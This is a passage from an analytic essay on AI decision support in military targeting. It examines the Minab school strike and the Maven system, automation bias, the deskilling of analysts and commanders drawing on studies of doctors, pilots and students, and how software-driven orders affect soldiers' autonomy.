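The military had at least two inquiries into the Iran school strike to draw on. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN, describes an independent investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), which also relays CNN, reports that a separate damage assessment confirmed within a week that the United States was responsible. By July the Pentagon had not authorised the last phase, which was supposed to identify the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally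 carries out that phase, but here it would have been examining its own work, because people briefed on the preliminary inquiry said that Central Command had taken the target's coordinates from outdated data the agency supplied.

#### An old record and a note nobody connected

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. ARY News reports that in 2016 a barrier went up between the two and the school got its own entrance. Satellite pictures also showed a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation. American databases still classified the site as a military facility.

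An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The United States therefore had the information for almost seven years, but it did not reach the people who chose the targets. An officer who checked the site against the main database would have found the same error and might have taken it for confirmation.

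The rush to prepare the opening assault made people less likely to look elsewhere for information. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming attack and that this left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The compound was a fixed target, and the public accounts do not explain why commanders had to hit it on the first day.

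Extra time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look at recent pictures or watch the site. Even brief surveillance on a school morning would probably have shown children arriving. A planner who believed the building was a barracks also had no reason to choose an hour when a school would be empty.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have been the ones to check the site. Congress had required the Pentagon to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commands understand where schools, clinics and large gatherings were. According to the lawmakers' letter, the center's staff fell from over 30 to seven, and Central Command's civilian-harm staff reportedly fell from over ten to one full-time employee. The letter dates from October, so the numbers may have been different in February. The Los Angeles Times reports that the depleted units never reviewed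 the Minab site.

Suppose a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare each of 1,000 planned targets with recent imagery. Ten people could finish in about 17 hours each, but one person would need 167 hours, almost a week without sleep. Reducing the team to one person would therefore make it impossible to complete this routine check before a fast-moving campaign began.

#### The warning staff expected from Maven

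Officials involved in the investigation also blame over-reliance on AI. They said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven apparently gave no such warning about the school, and staff may have taken its absence to mean the record was sound.

This would be an easy error of omission to make, because the absence of a warning can mean either that the software checked a record and found nothing wrong or that it never checked. Unless the display distinguishes the two, even a careful officer cannot tell which happened.

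Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault, Hindustan Times reports. Both statements could be true even if the officials' account is also true. If Maven was not designed to find stale records, it did not malfunction when it failed to flag one, but the staff who relied on it to do so still relied on it too much. How much they are to blame depends partly on their training. If instructors or manuals had led them to expect such warnings, the fault would lie largely with the organisation, as it did when the army trained Patriot crews to trust their system.

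After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. The tools suggest that an automated check was technically possible, but it might not have found the analyst's note, which was in an unconnected system. The tools could also encourage the same mistake. If someone reconfirmed a building's coordinates last month without checking who uses it, the record would look recent, and an officer who trusted the tools might not investigate further.

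#### Was it an AI failure?

The public first asked whether Claude had picked the school. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that this question had almost nothing to do with what happened, because targeting for the operation ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. He blames the targeting bureaucracy. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry in March likewise attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. The New Indian Express adds that available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

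The same kind of error can happen without modern AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but located it wrongly, and the final checks found no problem because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer questioned the target but could not stop the strike. As in Minab, someone had relevant information that did not reach or convince the people who could have acted on it.

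The Belgrade case makes it hard to argue that AI was necessary for the strike on Minab, but AI could still have made it more likely. Maven helped staff prepare targets quickly, so each target got less attention if the number of reviewers did not keep up. It may also have led staff to assume wrongly that a person or a system had already checked for old data. The Washington Post reported in March that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, but it is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the Minab target or only displayed a record that people had added years before.

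The legal finding did not depend on settling that. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. The mission cited a failure to take feasible precautions to verify whether the target was military, Sputnik reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. When the mission reported, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump had said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

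### Sorting the failures

Each of these cases involves several possible failures, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Failure | Gaza | Barisha and Somalia | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | Intelligence officers describe it | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Outdated data | Intelligence officers describe phones that had changed hands | No public evidence | Officials describe it, and satellite images support them |
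| Automation bias | Possible, given the reported 20-second checks | No public evidence | Officials describe it |
| Haste | Intelligence officers describe it | Looser rules sped up strikes in Somalia | Officials describe it |
| Staffing | No public evidence | More use of contractors in Somalia | Officials and lawmakers describe deep cuts |

A record that still links a phone to a militant who once owned it is outdated. If poorer families buy more second-hand phones, such records also bias the system against them.

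The error in Minab began with an outdated record. Correcting it would probably have taken the school off the target list, no matter how rushed and short-staffed the command was. More time, more reviewers or less trust in Maven would have helped only if they had led someone to the newer information. These safeguards still matter because large databases will always contain some outdated entries that people need to catch.

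Automation bias is the hardest of the five to establish from outside. In Gaza, officers who spent 20 seconds reviewing a name may have trusted Lavender too much, or doubted it and followed orders. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how accurate the officers thought it was and whether they were free to refuse.

Some of the most important decisions do not fit any of the five headings. The reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant targeted in Gaza and the relaxed strike rules in Somalia were choices about how much risk to impose on civilians. With accurate data and alert reviewers, the militaries would have applied these rules more reliably.

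Weapons can also miss. On 1 September 2026 an explosion killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. The lawmakers' letter cites a Washington Post report that US Navy aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one had missed. Someone who knew about the wedding could have advised the commander to wait until the guests had gone home, but better identification of the complex would not have prevented the miss.

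## Deskilling of commanders and staff

To catch the mistake at Minab, someone needed the skill to recognise a school from above and the time to look. Officers learn that skill by studying many images. If software examines the images for them for several years, they may lose it.

An analyst who read drone video for ten years, and has since spent three years confirming a computer's labels, may have lost the ability to interpret it unaided. A recruit who has only ever confirmed labels never acquired that ability, which leaves the army worse off because it no longer produces people who can do the work without the computer. Moral deskilling is the loss of the capacity for sound moral judgement through lack of practice. A morally deskilled commander might understand the tactical situation and recite the law, yet see nothing wrong with killing nine civilians to hit a lone lookout.

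Other failures can look like deskilling. Automation bias is a momentary lapse, and an officer who overlooks a drilling rig because of it may spot the rig at once with the software switched off, whereas a deskilled officer would miss it either way. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff were not deskilling either, because the people who left kept their skills and the Pentagon could in principle rehire them.

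### The skills at stake

Klaus worries about deskilling in the "manual" assessment of surveillance reports, which includes reading imagery. Besides naming the objects in a picture, an experienced analyst may notice that a supposed depot has no guards, or that the frame on a truck is too thin to hold a missile.

Officers learn to compare plans by drafting plans and watching them fail. A planner with that experience may see that the fastest of three courses of action depends on a single bridge. Judging whether to doubt a report depends partly on knowing which sources copy from each other and whom to call.

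Restraint means holding fire even when the law permits an attack and the system recommends one. Wood and Rebera mention philosophers' "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier hesitates to shoot an enemy who is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system could identify the enemy correctly but fail to detect the reason for hesitating.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

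The classic explanation of how automation erodes skill comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and to monitor the system the rest of the time.

Operators of an automated plant lose skill when they only monitor it. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and operators learn to control a plant only by doing so and seeing the results. After some years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. When the automatic control fails and the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant too, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

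Suppose software classifies 950 of every 1,000 vehicles and sends analysts the 50 it cannot, mostly half-hidden trucks in towns. Analysts who used to look at all 1,000 learned from the easy ones what an ordinary truck looks like, but new analysts see only the difficult ones. Bainbridge makes the same point about industrial plants, where automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

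Operators who suddenly take over from an automated system also lack context. In plants run by hand, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A targeting officer whose software has just failed may have a list of 60 vehicles and not remember why any of them is on it. Even a skilled officer would need time to catch up, so practice alone cannot solve this.

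Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained from doing the work manually, which later generations will not have. An army could test a decision-support system with officers who learned targeting in Iraq, see them cope well when it fails, and wrongly assume that their replacements would too. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Such training is also the easiest to cut, because it can seem unnecessary for years.

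### Vallor on military virtue

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applies the idea of deskilling to soldiers' morals. She starts from the premise that virtues such as courage, honour and compassion restrain soldiers in war, help to distinguish military force from criminal violence, and let soldiers return to a society that still regards them as members of its moral community. Without these virtues, she argues, peace after a war is likely to be shallow and full of distrust.

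Her next premise comes from Aristotle, who held that people become virtuous by practice. Someone learns honesty by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how. Moral skill does not guarantee virtue, because a skilled person may still act badly or act well for the wrong reasons. But a well-meaning person without the skill will often fail to act well.

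She then argues that automation removes opportunities to practise. Approving or vetoing a machine's proposals takes a narrower set of skills than making decisions oneself, especially if the supervisor has only a fraction of a second to respond or must watch dozens of machines. Most of her examples are autonomous weapons, but she also discusses an algorithm from West Point that ranked members of a terrorist network as targets and tended to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skills officers' work would still require if they came to rely on such rankings.

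Vallor also argues that supervisors deserve the authority to override a decision only if they have gained expertise by making decisions of the same or a similar kind and getting feedback on the results. If people stop making those decisions, nobody can become qualified to supervise them. She concludes that automation could deskill the military morally even if the machines' decisions were as good as human ones or better. She thinks that would be a loss in itself, much as it would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful things by hand because factories made them all.

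The premise that oversight requires command experience is too strong for some cases. A legal adviser who has never commanded can rightly stop a strike on a hospital, because that one fact about the target settles the matter. The premise is more convincing when someone has to weigh the consequences of delaying an attack against the lives of a family next door to the target.

Whether decision support removes moral practice depends on how people use it. A commander with Maven may consider more attacks in a week than a predecessor did in a year. This increases moral practice if the commander thinks each one through, but gives little practice in moral judgement if the commander simply clicks "approve" on most of them. Even before AI, commanders may have had little chance to learn to judge proportionality well, because armed forces often do not find out whom a strike killed. Vallor's argument is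 strongest where officers once made real decisions and got reliable feedback on them. She says that whether a given technology deskills its users is an empirical question, and notes that checklists and legal templates can crowd out moral reasoning even without a computer.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. Minab fits his account fairly well. The analyst who reportedly recorded changes at the site acted conscientiously, and more virtue would not have got the note to the people choosing targets. However, an institution also needs people who notice such changes, so Hovd's explanation and Vallor's can both be true.

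### The argument from practical wisdom

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, make a related argument about decision support itself in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, published in the Simons Center's *InterAgency Journal*. They begin with Aristotle's concept of phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to work out what one ought to do in particular circumstances. They argue that no set of rules can replace it because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter morally.

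Their second premise is that people acquire practical wisdom through habit, and that deferring to others is also a habit. An officer who accepts a recommendation without reflection 500 times has practised deferring rather than judging. They add that time pressure and uncertainty encourage officers to defer. They use another of Aristotle's terms, akrasia, or weakness of will, for the temptation to take a quick and technically correct answer at the expense of one's own judgement in the long run.

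Ringquist and Thompson conclude that a system can weaken its users' judgement even while it improves accuracy or reduces bias. An army that measured only the quality of decisions would not notice this decline until the system failed or met a case it could not handle. They do not oppose AI, and say an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. They describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza but decline to judge whether it deskilled the officers involved.

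The claim that commanders who defer to software lose practical wisdom needs more support. A commander who leaves the choice of missile to the software may have more attention for whether to attack at all, and so may exercise practical wisdom more. Not everyone who defers does so from weakness of will, either. Some officers sincerely believe the software's choices are better than their own, and sometimes they are right. The argument does fit someone like the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept".

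Ringquist and Thompson also call AI a multiplier of the soldier's ability, so that a soldier with a negative baseline would do even worse with it. This is doubtful as a general rule. In a Norwegian trial of AI in medicine, the software helped inexperienced doctors but made no measurable difference to experienced ones. If the same is true in a headquarters, AI will hide a lack of skill for as long as the software works, which makes deskilling harder to detect.

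### Evidence from doctors

The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video, much as a targeting system draws a box round a truck. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI for some colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies done before AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the fall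 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The researchers said in comments carried by The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They were surprised that detection fell further in centres that had started with higher rates. Some of that difference may be a statistical artefact, since a centre that has had an unusually good few months will tend to do worse in the next few, whatever equipment it uses.

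The study was observational, and other things changed when the AI was introduced. In remarks published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills were intact. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, places the evidence of lost skill among findings from single studies or designs open to such confounding.

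In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
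|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did measurably worse after the AI was removed, but the trial could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish decline. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

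The two results may be compatible, because the studies tested doctors at different times. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed, and suggest that deskilling may be temporary. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, a habit that could carry over to examinations without AI. A third study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

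A headquarters that loses its software in the middle of a campaign is closer to the Polish situation, because its staff were using the system until recently and expect to have it back soon. If skills return after a few months of unaided work, that would reassure a hospital that cancels its software contract, but it would be little help to a commander whose network is down for six hours.

### Evidence from pilots, students and programmers

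Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

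This differs a little from Bainbridge's prediction that fine physical control would suffer as well. It is also worrying for military staff, whose work is almost entirely mental. But the researchers did not test the pilots before they began to rely on automation, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat interface scored 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the later harm.

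In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it do the work, though the people who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious.

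These experiments are better evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill than that experts lose one. They also show that the tool's design matters. A trainee might learn something from a targeting system that required them to label a truck before seeing the system's label, and might learn nothing from one that showed its label first. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether the learners would have caught up.

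No published study appears to have measured whether officers get worse at targeting or planning after they start using a decision-support system. The West Point study of cadets tested how they responded to AI advice, not how well they worked after relying on AI for years. Vallor, Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements. An armed force could check for a decline fairly cheaply by testing its analysts on old imagery with known answers before they begin using Maven, and again every six months with the software off. It would need a comparison group of analysts not yet using Maven, because scores could also fall if the tests got harder or experienced analysts left. Moral deskilling would be harder to measure, since examiners may disagree about the right answer, but they could at least record which considerations officers raised unprompted.

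### When outages cancel the benefit

A force might reasonably accept some deskilling if its decisions improved overall. Suppose practised staff without software make 50 errors per 1,000 decisions. With software they make 12, but they fall out of practice, so they make 120 per 1,000 when the system is down. If *p* is the share of decisions that fall during outages, the overall number of errors per 1,000 is 12(1 − *p*) + 120*p*, or 12 + 108*p*. The force therefore makes fewer errors with the software as long as *p* is below 38/108, or about 35 percent.

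| Share of decisions during outages | Aided staff, out of practice | Aided staff who keep in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 22.8 | 15.8 |
| 20% | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| 35% | 49.8 | 25.3 |
| 50% | 66 | 31 |

On these invented figures, the software is worth having unless it is down more than a third of the time, and few armies would tolerate that much downtime. Staff can also use the software and keep in practice without it. The right-hand column assumes that those who do so still make only 50 errors per 1,000 decisions when the software is down. If it is down 10 percent of the time, keeping in practice prevents seven errors per 1,000 decisions, or nearly a third of the total.

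The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Outages may be most common during the heaviest fighting, when an enemy is jamming signals and attacking headquarters. If an error made in those conditions does four times as much harm as one at other times, whoever makes it, the break-even point drops from 35 percent to about 12 percent. The 12 errors that remain when the software works may also be the worst ones, if they all fall on one minority or on buildings whose use has changed.

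The software can also increase total errors by letting a force make more decisions. A force that made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions would make 60 in 5,000, even if its error rate fell to 12 per 1,000 and the system had no outages. If the system does fail, 20 people who have replaced 2,000 cannot do the work of those 2,000 by hand, however skilled they are.

The sum leaves out some factors that favour the software and others that count against it. During an outage a commander can often postpone attacks on depots and other fixed targets, and an attack that does not happen causes no wrongful deaths. But the figure of 120 would probably rise as officers who had learned the work by hand retired. The sum also leaves out outages that nobody notices. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.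 A map that stops receiving updates from one province without warning may still look normal, and its users would go on trusting it.

### Would new skills, simulators or selective loss be enough?

Defenders of automation reply that new skills replace the old ones. Vallor acknowledges that computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she also sees potential for moral "upskilling", but thinks that market and cultural forces do not currently favour it. In her earlier paper, she suggests that software might help, for instance by highlighting morally important features of a battlefield or giving soldiers feedback on their patterns of decision-making.

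An officer who works with Maven for a year may learn that it confuses drilling rigs with launchers at dusk. This skill is valuable while the system is running but useless when it is off, and it may lose its value when the model changes. New skills therefore compensate for lost ones only if they help with the same problems.

Wood and Rebera propose preventing the loss by delegating less. They treat judgement as a limited resource and argue that commanders should hand tasks to an opaque system only when their judgement would otherwise run out. A commander who starts the day at 100 and delegates anything should end it close to 0, and a higher number means they delegated too much. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy if the system always takes over the same narrow task first. A commander who ends every day close to 0 would also have little judgement left for an outage that night.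 Their rule further assumes that commanders use software as a last resort, but Maven is becoming the ordinary way to work.

Simulators can preserve some skills better than others. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but teaching fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence.

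Reading imagery should be easy to practise in exercises. An instructor can use real pictures and tell trainees at once whether they were right, which is more feedback than many analysts get in a war. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff planning both with and without AI, and exercises can include both. Vallor doubts that simulators have the moral weight to produce real virtue. A trainee who holds fire in a simulation loses a few points, while an officer who does so in a war may let an enemy escape who will kill people in the officer's unit. Still, armies already teach restraint in exercises, and rehearsing a refusal may make later ones easier.

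Some skills are not worth the effort of maintaining. Staffs used to copy coordinates between eight or nine programs, and few people would want officers to keep practising that. Vallor herself would allow automation where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, provided that soldiers have plenty of other opportunities to exercise moral judgement. An army deciding which skills to keep could ask whether its staff would need a skill to continue working when the system fails, or to notice that the system is wrong. Reading a drone picture and knowing whom to telephone about a depot meet both tests, while copying coordinates quickly meets neither. These tests do not cover restraint, which a commander needs most when the software is working perfectly and has found a lawful target.

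## The autonomy of soldiers and staff

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on reasons they have weighed themselves. A soldier can show restraint only if the order leaves something to decide. A corporal ordered to keep vehicles off a bridge acts autonomously by letting an ambulance through because the order was meant to stop an attack. The corporal would be equally autonomous in turning the ambulance back after remembering a warning about hijacked ones.

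The autonomy of soldiers and staff involves weighing reasons, whereas engineers call a drone autonomous if it can run without an operator. Autonomy also differs from rank. A private choosing where to dig a trench may exercise more autonomy than a general who signs whatever plan the software lists first, even though the general has far more authority.

Soldiers who think an order through usually still have to carry it out, so their autonomy is not a freedom to disobey. The law does limit the duty to obey. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, soldiers who commit a war crime on orders avoid criminal responsibility only if they had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Germany's Federal Administrative Court went further in 2005, when it cleared a staff officer, a major who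 had refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. Armies therefore expect soldiers to obey but also to recognise when they must not, which is difficult for soldiers who do not know what an order is for.

### Why armies want soldiers who think

According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik Mission Command*, mission command is the English term for Auftragstaktik, and writers agree on little beyond its basic meaning, which is that subordinates decide how to achieve the commander's aim. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a river crossing until six so that a convoy can get over. If the convoy crosses at five, the lieutenant knows the job is done. If the bridge collapses, the lieutenant can look for a ford without waiting for new orders.

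The US Army's reasons for this approach are mostly practical. According to the army's manual on command, quoted by Major Wayne Culbreth in the Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with the number of them. Units that understand the aim can also carry on when communications fail. The manual's cautionary example is the French army of 1940, whose "methodical battle" relied on central control and could not adapt quickly. Understanding the aim can protect civilians too, because a lieutenant who knows what an attack is meant to achieve may notice when it no longer serves that purpose.

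Announcing mission command does not produce lieutenants who decide for themselves. The British Army adopted it in 1987, but an internal review in 2004 found that orders during the invasion of Iraq had been much more detailed than those of twenty years earlier. For more than twenty years, Lithuania's military academy graded cadets mainly on reciting doctrine word for word, according to *Auftragstaktik*, an article in one of its journals. It did not add exercises in which cadets had to make decisions until the past decade or so.

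### Klaus's argument, step by step

Klaus fears that software will undo this tradition. He argues that better data lets a headquarters issue more detailed orders, which leave soldiers fewer decisions. Soldiers who make no decisions stop checking the system's output, even when they can see something that headquarters cannot. In his account, unchecked orders then lead to wrongful acts, which the soldiers excuse by saying they were "only following orders".

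The claim that live data leads headquarters to interfere in subordinates' decisions has the most support. Culbreth describes a brigade staff of 150 people who can watch a company's drone video live and type instructions to a platoon leader seven kilometres away and two levels down. He thinks the video makes senior officers feel present at the fight and tempted to run it. In a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, Major Salvatore Corrado likewise argues that real-time data draws senior leaders into micromanagement.

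Culbreth does not count how often this happens, and the British experience shows that orders can become more detailed without modern AI. But AI could let a headquarters micromanage many more units at once. Suppose a brigade has 36 platoons and an officer needs 15 minutes to write a detailed order. Sending every platoon a new order each hour would occupy nine officers full-time. If software drafts the orders and one officer approves each in a minute, that officer can send all 36 in 36 minutes.

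Detailed orders remove decisions, but the information in them can also create new ones. A squad that learns exactly where a machine gun is can choose between several ways round it. Some details, such as the boundary between two units, are meant to keep the units from shooting at each other. Soldiers lose the most autonomy when an order specifies the means but not the aim, because they then have no basis for changing the means.

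It is much less certain that soldiers stop checking decisions they do not make. Gun crews have long checked firing data for targets that somebody else chose, because their procedures require it. Soldiers also have a strong motive to check a route they will have to walk. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were averse to the software's advice, but rejecting advice is easier than rejecting an order. No published experiment appears to have tested whether soldiers check less when software writes their orders. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article on wargaming, calls generative AI's true effect on human thinking and decision making "unexplored".

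Klaus's last step combines wrongful acts with a bad excuse, but one may occur without the other. In court, the excuse fails if the order was manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Faulty data usually produces an order that looks lawful. A crew firing from far away at coordinates listed as a barracks has no sign that children are inside. The crew may be blameless, and being willing to question orders would not have helped them without a recent picture.

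### Minotaurs and centaurs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, go further than Klaus and argue that machines may come to direct human fighters. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compared human-machine teams to centaurs, which have a human head on a horse's body, because he expected people to lead. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will be more like minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body.

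The argument starts from the gap between AI and robotics. Software is good at sorting data and setting priorities, while robots struggle to cross mud or clear a building. This makes the officer who picks a target easier to replace than the soldiers who tow, position and load the gun. Some civilian workplaces already run this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns goods to whichever locations will save collection time, so workers could not find an item without its directions.

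Sparrow and Henschke argue that software's advice can effectively become orders without any change in the rules. Once a system that combines many sensors has proved reliable, a soldier who overrides it may put the whole squad in danger. Armies also face competitive pressure to follow the software, since an army that lets it allocate targets may be faster than one that waits for people to do so. There are also moral reasons to follow it, because better direction could prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive.

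Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated the argument on the podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*. Scharre replied that societies choose how to use a technology, and that some tasks may belong to people even if machines could do them better. He also said that armed forces were adopting AI slowly and that it made up only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Sparrow doubted that an army would feel free to choose if its enemy was winning with AI in command. He added that recruitment would suffer because few people would enlist to be "fodder for the machines".

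The minotaur argument is weakest where it relies on automation bias. Sparrow and Henschke treat the bias as well established, but later experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that soldiers are less deferential. The argument can hold without the bias, because a soldier may dislike the software and still follow it because it is right more often. Sparrow and Henschke also concede that whether a team is a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, a squad directed by software may belong to a company under a human captain.

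### Headsets and command software

Sparrow and Henschke's main example was a US Army headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens. The army has since dropped Microsoft's version and started a successor program, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril and Rivet were the first suppliers, and Elbit America joined them in March 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*. Anduril has built hundreds of sets and tested some with the 75th Ranger Regiment. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the army may choose between the suppliers in 2028.

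Anduril's glasses are supposed to show a map, routes and nearby drones, and recognise threats such as enemy trucks. RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, citing MIT Technology Review, adds that wearers could call for a medical evacuation by voice. Former soldiers and analysts at the research institute RAND doubt that anyone can follow the radio, the graphics and their surroundings at the same time.

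In *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, Terrill (2026) reports that Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that in turn commands robots and drones, the reverse of a minotaur. Rivet has delivered 70 prototypes. But the same display can just as easily carry orders from the software to the soldier, so the equipment alone does not determine who is in charge.

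The army is also building Next Generation Command and Control, a shared data system so far tried mainly at division level. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the army awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October 2026 to write applications for it. Culbreth writes that in one exercise the artillery received new software on a Sunday night, trained on it on Monday and used it live that afternoon. Soldiers can learn to operate the software in a few hours, but that is hardly enough time to learn in which conditions it tends to be wrong.

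This evidence shows that the US Army is buying equipment that could carry detailed orders to individual soldiers, but not that soldiers already take orders from software.

### A map, a route and an order

Suppose a sergeant wearing such a display is leading a squad towards a farmhouse at night. How much the sergeant can decide depends on what the display shows.

| | Map of enemy positions | Proposed route | Route, target and time under the captain's name |
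|---|---|---|---|
| What the sergeant can know | Where others have reported the enemy | Which way the software prefers, and perhaps why | What to do, but perhaps not why |
| What the sergeant can question | Each mark, by looking and listening | The route, by comparing it with the ground | The order, by radio, if there is time |
| What the sergeant can refuse | Nothing, since the map asks for nothing | The route, though an inquiry may later ask why | The order, at the risk of punishment |

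The map leaves the most room for judgement, though the sergeant may mistake an empty area for a safe one. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales made a similar distinction at a 2023 panel, reported in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). He said that people can catch errors in a picture of the situation, but that there is much less of a human buffer when a machine selects actions.

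If the software shows only a line along a stream, the sergeant cannot tell whether it avoided the road because of mines or because the road is longer. Another panellist, Jurriaan van Diggelen, suggested showing the advantages and drawbacks of several options. If the display showed that the road was shorter but that nobody had checked it for mines, the sergeant could weigh the shorter distance against the risk of mines.

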